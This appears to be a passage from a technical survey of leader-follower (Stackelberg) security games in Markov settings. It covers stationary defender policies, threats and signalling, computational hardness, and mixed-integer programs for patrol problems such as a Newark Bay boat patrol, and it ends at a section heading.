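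Let x = 1, y = 2 and both discount factors be 0.9. Suppose the defender always tolerates in state 1 and always expels in state 2. An attacker that stays in state 1 gets 0 forever. If it moves, it gains 1 now and loses 2 in the next period, when the defender sends it back. Moving is therefore worth 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8, so the attacker stays. The defender collects 1 in every period, for a discounted total of 10. If the game begins in state 2, the defender gets nothing in the first period, expels the attacker to state 1 and collects 1 in every period after that, for a discounted total of 0.9 × 10 = 9.

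The opposite policy, which expels in state 1 and tolerates in state 2, yields 9 from state 1 and 10 from state 2. A stationary policy that yielded 10 from both would have to keep the attacker wherever it started, because the defender never earns more than 1 per period. The attacker stays in a state only if its prospects there are better than in the other state by enough to make up for the 1 it would gain by moving. This cannot be true of both states, so no stationary policy is best from both.

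Randomizing does not produce a compromise either. Kudo and Akimoto show that the two outcomes, 10 and 9 or 9 and 10, are the only Pareto-optimal ones. No stationary policy can improve on either of them from one starting state without doing worse from the other. They propose aiming for Pareto-optimal policies when no stationary equilibrium exists.

A defender who knows where the game will start loses nothing, because it can choose the best policy for that state. If the game is equally likely to start in either state, each policy gives 9.5 on average, while a defender who can remember the starting state gets 10 from either one by using a different policy for each. The missing equilibrium is mainly a problem for algorithms such as value iteration, which rely on one policy being best from every state.

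Whether the equilibrium exists can depend on the defender's patience alone. In an earlier example from Bucarey and colleagues, the attacker starts in one state and can move to a second, which it can never leave. The defender wants it to move, and can either promise it good treatment in the second state or make the first state unattractive. With the promise, the defender loses 2 in every later period. Making the first state unattractive gives a smaller immediate payoff but no later losses. If the defender's discount factor is below 1/5, the promise is better for a game that starts in the first state. The defender would never make that promise in a game that starts in the second state, so no single policy is best from both. Above 1/5, the later losses outweigh the promise's larger immediate payoff, and a stationary equilibrium exists.

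### Zero-sum games

In a zero-sum Markov game where both players have the same discount factor, the conflict between states disappears. Making one state better for the attacker, to lure it there, makes that state worse for the defender by the same amount, so lowering the attacker's value everywhere is the same as raising the defender's.

Shapley's state-by-state method from the first section converges because discounting shrinks the difference between any two guesses about future values, and solving the one-shot zero-sum game in each state doesn't enlarge it. If every payoff in such a game changes by at most d, the game's value changes by at most d. Repeated solving therefore brings all guesses to the same limit, v(s). A defender who plays the optimal mixture for each state's game then gets at least v(s) from every starting state s, against any attacker. The attacker also has a stationary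 policy that holds the defender to at most v(s), whatever the defender does and however much it remembers.

Together, these two guarantees explain why being observed does not hurt the defender. An attacker who knows the policy cannot reduce the defender's value below v(s), because the guarantee covers every policy the attacker might choose. Commitment and memory cannot raise it above v(s). Ties are also harmless, because replies that are equally good for the attacker are equally bad for the defender.

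The smaller version of the boat game, with both discount factors at 0.9, illustrates this. The defender's best policy holds a fully informed attacker to 0.79. An attacker who sees the boat but knows nothing of the policy can also get 0.79, so learning the policy through surveillance would not help. While the boat is at its base, this attacker waits with probability 0.73 and otherwise attacks A or B at random. When the boat is at A or B, the attacker attacks the other. If the boat stays at its base, the attacker expects 0.27 × 1 + 0.73 × 0.9 × 0.79 ≈ 0.79. If the boat leaves, the attacker expects 0.27 × 0.5 + 0.73 × 0.9 × 1 ≈ 0.79.

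This holds only if the attacker learns the probabilities but not the boat's next move, and only if the players' discount factors are equal. If the attacker's discount factor is 0.5 and the defender's is 0.1, as in the earlier tie-breaking example, their payoffs sum to zero in each period but their discounted totals do not, so the game isn't zero-sum.

In *Zero-Sum Stochastic Stackelberg Games*, Goktas, Zhao and Greenwald extend Shapley's argument to games where players choose from continuous ranges and the leader's choice can restrict the follower's options. They show that these games always have a stationary Stackelberg equilibrium, even though a Nash equilibrium may not exist, and that the Stackelberg equilibrium is best from every state. Moving first can be a disadvantage in such games. In the boat game, being observed does not hurt the leader, because each player chooses from a finite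 list and can randomize, so the order of play does not affect the value.

### Other classes with a stationary equilibrium

In a team game, both players have the same payoffs and discount factor. Vorobeychik and Singh's corrected paper proves that a stationary equilibrium exists by treating the pair as one decision maker who picks both actions. The game is then a Markov decision process, which has an optimal stationary policy. The leader commits to its half of that policy. The follower's half is then a best response, because any reply better for the follower would also be better for the pair, whose policy is already optimal.

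A myopic attacker has a discount factor of exactly 0, so its reply in each state depends only on the defender's probabilities in that state. The defender's plan for one state cannot change the attacker's behaviour in another, so the defender can improve its policy state by state without conflict. Bucarey and colleagues prove that this leads to a single policy that is best from every starting state.

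They prove the same result for games in which only the defender controls the transitions, so the attacker's action may affect payoffs but not the next state. When the attacker compares two actions, the expected future value is the same for both and cancels out. A patient attacker therefore behaves exactly like a myopic one, provided that the defender's policy is stationary. If the defender remembers past actions, the attacker's choice does affect its expected future value, which no longer cancels. This happens in Conitzer's game, even though neither player influences the transitions.

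| Class | Why one stationary policy is best from every state | Can memory do better? |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum, equal discount factors | What hurts the attacker helps the defender equally, in every state | No |
| Team games | The two players act as a single decision maker | No |
| Myopic attacker | The attacker responds only to the current state's probabilities | No |
| Only the defender controls transitions | The attacker's choice has no effect on its future | Yes |

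Memory can't help the defender in the first class, because the attacker can always hold the defender's payoff to v(s), or in the second, because no policy beats the pair's joint optimum. It can't help against a myopic attacker either, because threats about later periods don't affect one who ignores those periods.

Outside these classes, an equilibrium isn't guaranteed to exist, even if the game never returns to a state it has left. The enter-or-leave game has this property, but no stationary policy is best from both states.

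### Which classes fit a multi-step attack

Few multi-step attacks fit any of the four. Team games are irrelevant by definition. A myopic attacker is hard to reconcile with a multi-step attack, since an intruder who scans a network today to steal data next month is planning ahead. A myopic attacker would scan only if the immediate reward were at least as high as that of any other action available that day. It isn't safe to treat a very impatient attacker as myopic either. In Bucarey and colleagues' example, with an impatient defender, the equilibrium fails to exist for every attacker discount factor above 0.

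The class where only the defender controls transitions suits repeated raids better than intrusions. Smugglers who choose a crossing each night would fit it if patrols move according to the defender's plan alone. An intruder who moves from one machine to the next changes the state with every success. The boat game also falls outside this class because an attack ends the game. The police patrol that Bucarey and colleagues use as their application falls outside it too, because the state includes the attacker's location.

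Zero-sum games are the most useful of the four. They fit some patrols well but networks less well, because a defender who shuts down a server to stop an intruder suffers a loss that the intruder does not gain, and the intruder may value the data differently from its owner. Small departures from zero-sum are enough to lose the guarantee that the best stationary policy is optimal. When Vorobeychik and Singh make the attacker in the boat game risk-averse, the game is no longer zero-sum, and the policies they compute are the best stationary ones but not provably optimal.

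A defender can use Shapley's result in a game that is not zero-sum by planning as if the attacker's payoffs were the exact opposite of its own. The resulting stationary policy guarantees the defender at least v(s), whatever the attacker's payoffs, patience, knowledge, memory or way of breaking ties. However, this approach gives up deterrence. In Conitzer's game v(1) is −M, while a defender who can see the attacker's action and make a credible threat loses nothing.

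## Defences that use memory, threats and signals

In Conitzer's counterexample, the defender could punish the attacker without reducing its own payoff. Punishment usually reduces the defender's payoff too, and the effectiveness of a threat then depends on how firmly the defender is committed to carrying it out.

### Threats that last

Suppose an intruder has a foothold on a server. In each period the defender either runs the server or shuts it down. The intruder either lurks, using a little of the server's computing power, or steals data. Payoffs are listed with the defender's first, and both players have a discount factor of 0.9.

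| | Intruder lurks | Intruder steals |
|---|---|---|
| Defender runs the server | 4, 1 | 0, 3 |
| Defender shuts it down | −1, 0 | −1, 0 |

The game has only one state, so a stationary policy is a single probability of running the server. Whenever the server is up, stealing gives the intruder three times the payoff of lurking, so the intruder steals. The defender's best stationary policy is to leave the server running and get a payoff of 0.

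A defender with memory can commit to running the server until the first theft and then shutting it down forever. Lurking forever is worth 10 to the intruder, while a theft is worth 3 and ends the intruder's income. The intruder therefore lurks, and the defender gets 4 in every period, for a total of 40.

Game theorists call a policy that punishes one deviation for the rest of the game a grim trigger. This one also hurts the defender by 1 in every period. If the defender couldn't commit to it, the intruder could steal once and count on the defender to restart the server, since running it is better for the defender whatever the intruder does next. Letchford and colleagues note that the power to commit makes such a threat credible.

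If a threat works, the defender never carries it out, so the defender's expected payoff doesn't fall even if the punishment would hurt the defender too. Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer (2024), in *Efficiently Solving Turn-Taking Stochastic Games with Extensive-Form Correlation*, prove that in games where only one player moves in each state, a leader loses nothing by always threatening the harshest punishment available. This greatly simplifies planning, because after a deviation the leader only has to minimize the follower's payoff, a zero-sum problem it can solve in advance.

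Permanent shutdown, the harshest threat, is a poor choice if the alarm can go off by mistake. Shutting the server down for three periods is enough to deter the intruder, because a theft followed by three empty periods and a return to lurking is worth 3 + 0.9⁴ × 10 ≈ 9.56, less than the 10 from continuing to lurk. If the alarm goes off by mistake in 5% of the periods in which the intruder lurks, the defender's total falls from 40 to about 24.5 with the permanent shutdown, but only to about 34.6 with the three-period one, and the intruder still slightly prefers to lurk.

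The threat also depends on the attacker's patience. An intruder whose discount factor is below 2/3 values the lost income at less than the extra 2 it gets by stealing, so it steals anyway. The attacker has to know about the threat as well, which is hard to learn by watching a defender who never carries it out.

Finally, the defender has to detect thefts, though not every one. In the server game, the threat of permanent shutdown still deters the intruder if the defender detects each theft with a probability of at least 2/9, because an intruder who keeps stealing soon triggers the shutdown.

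### Revealing the draw

A leader can also influence the follower by giving it information. The leader commits to a rule that picks the leader's action at random and tells the follower something about that action before the follower moves. Researchers call this correlation, because the follower's action then varies with the leader's.

The game from Letchford and colleagues in which the leader gains from being observed illustrates this. Only the follower has a choice in the first state. It can leave, which ends the game with a payoff of 1 for the follower and 0 for the leader, or enter. Entering gives neither player anything immediately and leads to the following game, played once without discounting. The table uses 0.1 in place of the paper's arbitrarily small number.

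| | Follower plays L | Follower plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays U | 2, 0.1 | 0, 0 |
| Leader plays D | 0, 0 | 0, 2 |

The leader gains only if the follower enters and then plays L against U. Without signals, L is a best response only if the leader plays U at least 95% of the time. But then the second state is worth at most 0.1 to the follower, so the follower leaves for a payoff of 1. If the leader plays U less often, a follower who enters plays R, so the leader gets 0 in either case.

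Suppose the leader tosses a fair coin after the follower has entered, announces the result, and plays U on heads and D on tails. The follower matches the announcement and gets 0.1 or 2, which averages 1.05, so it enters. The leader gets 2 half the time, or 1 on average. Memory would not have achieved this, because the game would be over before the leader could punish any earlier move by the follower.

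The leader must commit to the announcement as well as to the coin, because after tails it would rather announce heads and play U, and a follower who suspected this would not enter.

In a one-shot game with two players, signals don't help the leader, as Conitzer and Korzhyk (2011) explain in *Commitment to Correlated Strategies*. After each signal, the follower gives its best response to the mixture of leader actions that goes with that signal. The leader can therefore find the signal with the highest payoff and always commit to its mixture. In the two-by-two game of the first section, a leader who alternates between a 50/50 mixture (worth 2.5) and plain U (worth 1) would do better to always use the 50/50 mixture.

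This argument fails in the entry game, where the announcement of heads is worth 2 to the leader and tails is worth nothing. If the leader dropped tails, the follower would expect only 0.1 and stay out, so the leader has to keep tails to get the 2 from heads.

Signals also help in one-shot games with three or more players. Conitzer and Korzhyk describe a refuge manager who wants to draw a lion into the open while a photographer looks for it. The manager tosses a coin to decide which of two places to visit, tells the lion to go to the other, and tells the photographer to stay at home. Both obey, because the lion meets nobody and the photographer would have only a 50% chance of finding it.

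### Neither too early nor too late

The second example from Letchford and colleagues has no simultaneous moves, and the leader's signal works only at one point in the game.

| State | Who moves | Choice | Leader gets | Follower gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Follower | Stop | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | Follower | Go on to state 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Follower | Stop | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | Follower | Go on to state 3 | 0 | 0 |
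| 3 | Leader | Reward | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | Leader | Refuse | 0 | 0 |

The leader wants the follower to stop in state 2. Without signals, the follower stops there only if the chance of a reward in state 3 is at most 1/3. State 2 is then worth 1 to the follower, so the follower stops in state 1 to collect 2, and the leader gets nothing.

The leader could instead toss a fair coin to decide between reward and refusal, and announce the result while the follower is in state 2. If the result is a reward, the follower continues and gets 3. If it is a refusal, the follower stops and gets 1, and the leader gets 2. In state 1, the follower therefore expects 2 from continuing, the same as it gets by stopping at once. It breaks the tie in the leader's favour by continuing, so the leader expects 1.

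An announcement in state 1 would come too early, because a follower who heard of a refusal would stop immediately. An announcement in state 3 would come too late, because the follower in state 2 would know only that the odds are even. It would expect 1.5 from going on, so it would not stop. State 2 would then be worth only 1.5 to the follower, so it would never leave state 1. Either way the leader gets 0. A defender using signals like this has to know how far the attacker has got, since the same message would not work one step earlier or later.

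### What commitment and signals are each worth

In that game the leader needs both commitment and signals to gain anything. Letchford and colleagues also construct games in which one of the two provides nearly all of the leader's gain and the other almost none.

To isolate the value of signals without commitment, they use the correlated equilibrium, in which a mediator draws a pair of actions and privately recommends one to each player, and neither player gains by disobeying. Conitzer and Korzhyk show that, in a one-shot game, finding the leader's best commitment is nearly the same problem as finding its favourite correlated equilibrium. The only difference is that a committed leader needs no incentive to obey, so a leader who can commit never does worse than in that equilibrium.

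Commitment provides nearly everything in a one-shot game like this one:

| | Follower plays L | Follower plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays U | 0.01, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Leader plays D | 0, 0 | 0.99, 1 |

Without commitment, the players play U and L, as in the two-by-two game of the first section. This is the only correlated equilibrium, and it gives the leader 0.01, while committing to D gives it 0.99. Replacing 0.01 with a small enough positive number makes the ratio of these payoffs as large as one likes.

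In the opposite example, the follower gives up a payoff of 0.5 if it enters a second state, where the players need to match actions. Valued from the start of the game, one match gives the leader 1 and the follower 0.01, and the other gives the reverse. If the players share a coin, they can use it to pick the match, so each expects 0.505 and the follower enters. Without a shared coin, the leader has to play for the follower's preferred match at least half the time to get the follower to enter. The follower then always plays for that match, and the leader can get no more than 0.02 from the whole game.

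These games show what is possible, and their authors built them to make the ratios extreme. They say little about an ordinary game.

### Which policies are hard to compute

Letchford and colleagues divide the problem of finding the leader's best policy into six cases. Five are NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every instance in polynomial time unless P = NP.

| | No memory (stationary policy) | Fixed number of past periods | Unlimited memory |
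|---|---|---|---|
| Without signals | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| With signals | NP-hard | NP-hard | Approximate solution in polynomial time |

The proof for stationary policies encodes a logic puzzle called 3-SAT as a game. The puzzle consists of clauses such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true", and the task is to set the variables so that every clause is true. The game starts in a random clause. Play can then move to a state for one of the clause's variables, where the leader sets that variable to true or false. The follower cooperates only if the setting makes the clause true.

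A stationary leader must give x the same value regardless of which clause came before, so it gets the full payoff only if one assignment satisfies every clause. Finding the best stationary policy therefore determines whether such an assignment exists.

For a leader who remembers a fixed number of periods, the proof inserts that many empty periods before each variable state, so the leader has forgotten the clause by the time it has to choose. This does not work against a leader with unlimited memory, who can set x to true after one clause and false after another, and so satisfy every clause.

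For unlimited memory without signals, the proof uses the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items whose total weight stays within a limit. For each item, the leader decides whether to commit to an action that gains it the item's value and makes the follower lose the item's weight. At the start, the follower can refuse to play and lose an amount equal to the weight limit. It plays only if the chosen items weigh no more than that, so the leader's best commitment solves the knapsack problem.

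The leader must include each item fully or not at all, because the follower avoids the outcome the leader wants unless the costly action is certain. With signals, the leader can include an item some fraction of the time by tossing a coin when play reaches it and announcing the result. Suppose the limit is 4, one item has value 6 and weight 3, and another has value 5 and weight 2. Without signals the leader can take only one of them, so it takes the first and gets 6. With signals it always takes the second item and takes the first item two thirds of the time, for 5 + 4 = 9. Besides raising the leader's payoff, signals make it easier to compute, because a knapsack that allows fractions of items can be filled in order of value per unit of weight.

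### A set of payoffs for each state

Value iteration stores one number for each state, which isn't enough for a leader who can promise different futures after different histories. The leader's best promise depends on what the follower was offered earlier. Letchford and colleagues instead store, for each state, every pair of leader and follower payoffs that some plan can achieve from there on.

The game with the early and late signals shows how this works, going backwards.

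1. In state 3 the leader can give the follower anything from 0 to 3 and gets 0 itself.
2. In state 2 the follower can always get 1 by stopping. Any plan must therefore give it at least 1. The leader can achieve (2, 1) by promising to refuse, with its own payoff first, or (0, v) for any v from 1 to 3 by promising a reward with the right probability. Signals add every average of these points, which fills in a triangle with corners (2, 1), (0, 1) and (0, 3).
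3. In state 1 the follower can get 2 by stopping, so only the points that give it at least 2 survive. The best of them for the leader is (1, 2), halfway between (2, 1) and (0, 3).

The fair coin gives the point (1, 2). Without signals the triangle is not filled in, and every point that gives the follower at least 2 gives the leader 0.

If play can return to earlier states, there is no last state to start from. The method for that case is a modified version of an algorithm called QPACE. MacDermed, Narayan and colleagues, in *Quick Polytope Approximation of all Correlated Equilibria in Stochastic Games*, designed the original to find all correlated equilibria of a Markov game, assuming that the players observe and remember all past actions. The algorithm starts with sets that are certainly too large and shrinks them in rounds:

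1. For each pair of actions in each state, add the immediate payoffs to the discounted average of the next states' sets. The result contains every total that could follow the pair of actions.
2. Write down the conditions under which the players obey their recommendations. Obeying must be worth at least as much as the best disobedient action followed by a grim trigger.
3. Find the payoff pairs that meet these conditions, and use them as the state's new set.

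Exact sets can gain more corners with each round. QPACE avoids this by enclosing each set in a polygon whose sides have fixed directions, so it stores only how far out each side lies. Finding that distance takes one linear program per side, and the solution from the previous round is usually a good starting point. On games with ten states and two actions per player, QPACE was about 240 times faster than the authors' earlier method.

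To compute commitments, Letchford and colleagues changed only the second step. They dropped the leader's conditions, because a committed leader will carry out its part even when it would rather not. They show that the modified method approximates the exact sets to within a chosen error in polynomial time.

Because of the error, the follower may still gain slightly by disobeying. An attacker who does so could reduce the defender's payoff by much more than the error, as ties did in the boat game. *Contracting With a Reinforcement Learning Agent by Playing Trick or Treat* (2024) addresses this problem in a related setting, where a principal pays an agent to act in a changing environment. Its algorithm turns an approximate policy into one that the agent has no reason to disobey, at a bounded loss to the principal. The policies are in "promise form", which means they track the future payoff the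 principal currently owes the agent instead of the whole history.

*Stochastic Principal-Agent Problems* (2023) studies another model of this kind, in which each side can see things that the other cannot. Its algorithm also works with sets of payoffs, and finds an approximately optimal policy for a finite number of periods in time polynomial in 1/ε, where ε is the permitted error.

### How much commitment adds in random games

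Letchford and colleagues used their algorithm to measure the value of commitment in typical games. They generated 1,000 random games for each setting, usually with five states, two actions per player and a discount factor of 0.9, and scaled each player's payoffs to between 0 and 1.

They compared three outcomes for the leader. In the first, the leader commits and can send signals. In the second, it cannot commit but can choose its favourite correlated equilibrium. The third is a bargaining solution that favours equal gains for both players and represents cases where neither player can dictate the equilibrium.

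The gap between the first two was small and shrank as the players became more patient. Patient players can threaten each other effectively without commitment, so many outcomes that would otherwise require it become equilibria. The gap to the bargaining solution stayed large. Most of the leader's gain came from being able to choose among equilibria. The follower's losses were larger still and grew with patience. Giving the players more actions slightly reduced the extra gain from commitment.

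This is weak evidence about security, because payoffs drawn independently at random leave much more room for cooperation than a conflict between a defender and an intruder does. The uncommitted leader in the comparison also has threats, memory and a shared signal, so the comparison doesn't show how much a defender with a stationary policy would gain from any of these. The experiments do show that the method is practical for small games, since its running time grew about linearly with the number of states, the number of action pairs and 1/ε.

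### Games in which players take turns

For some time it was unclear whether an exact solution with signals is also easy to find. In *Computation of Stackelberg Equilibria of Finite Sequential Games*, Bošanský, Brânzei and colleagues found polynomial-time algorithms for games written out as trees, where every history has its own branch. They withdrew an earlier proof that the problem is hard when different histories can lead to the same state, because it contained an error, and left that case open.

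A game can have far more histories than states. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, two players take turns removing one or two matches from a pile. With 30 matches, the number left and whose turn it is define about 60 states, but there are more than 1.3 million ways to empty the pile.

Zhang and colleagues solved the problem exactly, in polynomial time, for games in which only one player moves in each state and the number of periods is finite. They first compute what the follower could get in each state by deviating and then suffering the harshest punishment. Because only one player moves at a time, this amount depends only on the state, whereas with simultaneous moves it would also depend on what the leader was about to do.

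The remaining problem is to find the best joint plan that never offers the follower less than this minimum, which is 2 in state 1 and 1 in state 2 of the three-state example. For each action in each state, the best achievable combinations of payoffs form a curve, which may have exponentially many corners. The algorithm needs only the point where the follower receives exactly the minimum, such as (1, 2) in the example. It finds this point by a binary search over the weights on the two players' payoffs, without computing the whole curve. It stores every result, so it never computes the same point twice.

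The result applies to an intrusion in which the defender and the intruder take turns, but not to the patrol boat, which moves at the same time as the attacker.

### Players with different discount factors

Memory can also help in games that look zero-sum. In *Asymmetrically Discounted Stochastic Games*, Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026) study games in which one player's gain in each period is the other's loss, but the leader is more patient than the follower.

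In one of their examples, the discount factors are 0.9 for the leader and 0.1 for the follower. The follower can stay where it is and get 0, or move to a second state. There the leader either pays the follower 1 and sends it back, or collects 1 from it in that period and every later one. If the leader always collects, the follower stays put and the leader gets 0. If the leader pays the follower and sends it back with probability 10/19, the follower expects to break even and moves. The leader then expects about 6.6, because it gives later payments much more weight than the follower does.

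Memory helps the leader in a second example, where the leader's discount factor is 0.9 and the follower's is 2/3. Play reaches the leader's state either directly or through a detour, each with probability ½. There the leader can either collect 1 from the follower in every later period or collect nothing. On the detour, the follower can quit at no cost, or take 1 from the leader and continue to the leader's state. If the leader always collects, the follower quits on the detour. The leader does best to collect for certain after the direct route and with probability ¾ after the detour, which is just low enough for the follower to continue. This gives the leader 6.33. A stationary policy must use the same probability after both routes and gives at most 5.32. The leader needs to remember only which route play took, which both players can see.

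Finding the best stationary policy in these games is NP-hard, and so is finding the best policy that may also depend on the number of periods played. The problem becomes easier if the leader can pay the follower to agree to a plan. In the first example, a payment of 1/9 at the start covers the follower's entire discounted loss from being made to pay forever, and leaves the leader with 8.89. Bahmani and colleagues show that, if the discount factors are not too close together, finding the best plan with payments is no harder than solving an ordinary zero-sum game in which both players discount equally. The players may need to vary their behaviour for a limited number of periods before settling on a stationary plan. Their program solved a pursuit game with 209,307 states in under nine minutes, but ran out of time on two smaller games when the discount factors were 0.55 and 0.50.

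The payments work only if the follower is bound to the plan as well as the leader. The follower accepts or rejects the whole plan before the first move and cannot back out later. A real attacker could take the payment of 1/9 and stay where it was. A defender who cannot hold the attacker to a contract has to use the version without payments, where the hardness results apply.

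## Computing a state-only defence with mathematical programming

Even if the defender settles for a stationary policy, finding the best one is NP-hard, and *On Dynamic Programming Theory for Leader-Follower Stochastic Games* proves that the problem stays NP-hard when the defender is not allowed to randomize. Vorobeychik and Singh therefore wrote it as a mathematical program, with a quantity to maximize and constraints on the unknowns, and used general-purpose solvers to search for the best policy.

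### The program

The main unknowns are the defender's probabilities π(a | s). The program also has to work out the attacker's reply. Let φ(b | s) be 1 if the attacker plays b in state s and 0 otherwise, and let V₁(s) and V₂(s) be the discounted totals that the defender and the attacker expect from state s. For either player i, write

Qᵢ(s, b) = Σ π(a | s) · [ rᵢ(s, a, b) + γᵢ · Σ P(s′ | s, a, b) · Vᵢ(s′) ]

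for the total that player i expects if the attacker plays b in state s and both players follow their policies afterwards. The program maximizes Σ β(s) · V₁(s), where β(s) is the probability that the game starts in state s. In every state, the unknowns must satisfy four constraints:

1. The probabilities π(a | s) are not negative and add up to 1.
2. φ(b | s) is 1 for exactly one attacker action b and 0 for the others.
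3. 0 ≤ V₂(s) − Q₂(s, b) ≤ (1 − φ(b | s)) · Z for every attacker action b, where Z is a large constant.
4. V₁(s) − Q₁(s, b) ≤ (1 − φ(b | s)) · Z for every attacker action b.

Constraint 2 gives the attacker one definite reply in each state, which is enough against a stationary policy.

Constraint 3 makes the reply a best response. Its left half requires V₂(s) to be at least as high as the value of every action. For the chosen action, φ is 1 and the right side is 0, so V₂(s) must equal the value of that action, which must then be the best available. For every other action, the right side is Z, which is too large to restrict V₂(s). Bucarey and colleagues give a safe size for Z, twice the attacker's largest payoff divided by 1 − γ₂. With payoffs up to 1 and a discount factor γ₂ of 0.95, Z is 40.

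Constraint 4 keeps V₁(s), the defender's payoff, from exceeding what the defender gets from the attacker's chosen action, and the maximization pushes it up to that amount. If several replies tie for the attacker, the solver picks the one that is best for the defender, so the program assumes the strong convention on ties.

The attacker's payoffs r₂ and discount factor γ₂ appear only in constraint 3, through Q₂. In the smaller boat game, if the boat leaves the base for A and for B with probability 0.3 each, an immediate attack is worth 0.7. If γ₂ is 0.9, constraint 3 rules out an immediate attack. The attack would require V₂ to be 0.7, but V₂ must be at least the value of waiting, which would then be 0.9 × (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.7) ≈ 0.79. If γ₂ is 0.5, waiting is worth only 0.44, and the constraint allows the attack.

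If the defender enters the wrong γ₂, the program still has a solution and gives no warning. But the policy is the best one against a different attacker, and V₁ is the payoff expected against that attacker.

### Why the program is hard to solve

In a one-shot game, the defender's probabilities multiply known payoffs, so the problem becomes a linear program once the attacker's reply is fixed. In a Markov game they also multiply the next-state values V₁(s′) and V₂(s′), which are unknown because they depend on the same probabilities. Fixing the attacker's reply in every state therefore still leaves a nonlinear problem, and the number of combinations of replies grows exponentially with the number of states.

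In the boat game, the products make the value of the base nonlinear in p. Against an attacker who waits with a discount factor of 0.9, this value is W = 1.8p / (0.1 + 1.8p), which gives 0.64 at p = 0.1 and 0.84 at p = 0.3. At p = 0.2 it gives 0.78, above the average of 0.74. Linear methods rely on the average of two valid solutions being valid too. Without that property, a solver can stop at a policy that no small change improves, even though a much better one exists.

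### Restricting the probabilities to a grid

Vorobeychik and Singh remove the products by letting the defender use only certain probabilities, such as 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. For each state, action and grid value, a variable d is 1 if the defender uses that value and 0 otherwise. The program now multiplies d by an expected future value F, and linear constraints can express the product of a yes-or-no variable and an ordinary one. A new variable w stands for the product and must satisfy

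- −Z · d ≤ w ≤ Z · d, which forces w to be 0 when d is 0;
- F − Z · (1 − d) ≤ w ≤ F + Z · (1 − d), which forces w to equal F when d is 1.

The result is a mixed-integer linear program, in which the objective and constraints are linear but some variables must be whole numbers. Solvers for this type of program can systematically search the combinations of whole-number values and prove that they have found the best solution. However, the program needs many yes-or-no variables. A game with five states, two actions per player and five grid values needs 50 for the defender's probabilities and 10 for the attacker's replies. The formula in the paper also contains an error, as it subtracts the discounted future value where it should add it.

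The grid limits the defender's choice of probabilities, but Constraint 3 still computes the attacker's best response, so a policy from the grid achieves the payoff that the solver reports, subject to ties. It is an open question how much the defender loses by not being able to use the probabilities between grid points.

### The error bound and a gap in its proof

Rounding the defender's policy changes its payoff only slightly if the attacker's reply stays the same. A Nash equilibrium remains approximately an equilibrium after rounding because each player's possible gain from deviating is calculated with the others' strategies held fixed. After a commitment, however, the attacker responds to the rounded policy, so its reply can change. In the two-by-two game of the first section, rounding the leader's probability from 0.5 down to 0.4 reduces its payoff from 2.5 to 2.4. Rounding up to 0.6 makes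 the follower switch to L, and the leader's payoff falls to 0.6.

Vorobeychik and Singh state a bound for one-shot games that allows for this. Let ε be the largest possible distance between a probability and the nearest grid value, which is 0.05 for steps of 0.1. The best grid strategy then gives the defender at least

the unrestricted optimum − ε · maxᵦ Σₐ |r₁(a, b)|.

For the two-by-two game, the sums are 1 for L and 5 for R, so steps of 0.1 should lower the leader's payoff by at most 0.25.

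The proof fixes the attacker's reply to the best commitment and uses only the defender strategies against which that reply is optimal. The defender's payoff is linear over these strategies, so changing each probability by at most ε lowers the payoff by at most ε times the sum. The best strategy on the whole grid does at least as well.

This argument holds only if some grid point within ε of the optimum also leaves the attacker's reply unchanged, and the definition of ε does not guarantee that such a point exists. The bound can fail even in a small game. Let p be the probability that the defender plays U. The attacker gets p − 0.56 from attacking in the north, 0.54 − p from attacking in the south and 0 from staying away. The defender gets 1 if the attacker stays away and 0 otherwise. The attacker stays away only if p is between 0.54 and 0.56, and a grid with steps of 0.1 has no point in that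 range. The best grid strategy therefore gives the defender 0, while the formula gives a lower bound of 1 − 0.05 × 2 = 0.9.

A grid with steps of 0.01 would solve this game, but a finer grid does not always fix the problem. If both thresholds were exactly 1/3, the attacker would stay away only at p = 1/3, which no decimal grid contains.

For Markov games, the authors conclude that a fine enough grid comes arbitrarily close to the best stationary policy, but they give no formula. The one-shot formula does not carry over directly because W in the boat game is not linear in p. In practice, a defender can solve the program on several grids, including some with unusual spacing, and check whether the payoff converges.

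Vorobeychik and colleagues tested the effect of grid size on patrolling games with 5 to 50 targets, refining the grid from steps of 1 to steps of 0.02. Steps of 0.1 did about as well as steps of 0.02. But these games were zero-sum, so ties between the attacker's best responses did not affect the defender, and rounding could not make the defender's payoff jump. The test is therefore weak evidence that a coarse grid is good enough for general-sum games.

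### Exact against approximate

Vorobeychik and Singh compared the two programs on 100 random games with two actions per player and discount factors of 0.95. The payoffs depended only on the state and lay between 0 and 1. They ran the exact program's solver from ten random starting points to reduce the risk of stopping at a poor policy, and gave the approximate program five grid values.

| States | Program | Defender's average payoff | Average time (seconds) |
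|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Exact | 9.83 | 375 |
| 5 | Grid | 10.16 | 5 |
| 6 | Exact | 9.64 | 1,964 |
| 6 | Grid | 11.26 | 25 |

The grid program solved every game, ran more than 70 times faster than the exact program, and found better policies. The exact program has the higher optimum in principle, but its solver did not reach it and, in 20% of the games, found no policy that satisfied the constraints.

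A defender that chose a policy without looking at its own payoffs would expect about 0.5 per period, or 10 in total. In the table, the exact solver did no better than that, and with five states the grid program did only slightly better.

Adding one state multiplied both running times by about five. If that rate continued, the grid program would take more than three hours for ten states on the same equipment.

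### Patrols for Newark Bay

The program also works when the players' interests are not exactly opposed. In the boat game with all five locations, Vorobeychik and Singh made the attacker risk-averse by replacing each payoff u with 1 − e^(−αu), where a higher α means greater risk aversion. They computed the best stationary patrol for a risk-neutral attacker and for α = 1 and α = 5, with a common discount factor of 0.1, 0.75 or 0.999.

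As the attacker became more risk-averse, the best patrol became more random and the boat visited more locations. This is probably because risk aversion makes the targets more equally attractive. Under the formula, a location worth 0.5 is half as attractive as one worth 1 to a risk-neutral attacker, but 62% as attractive at α = 1 and 92% at α = 5. A highly risk-averse attacker cares mostly about its chance of success, so it will attack a less valuable target if the boat leaves it unguarded, and the defender has to spread its patrols.

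The effect faded as the players became more patient. A patient attacker waits for a moment when its attack is certain to succeed, so its dislike of risk no longer matters.

### Where the game starts

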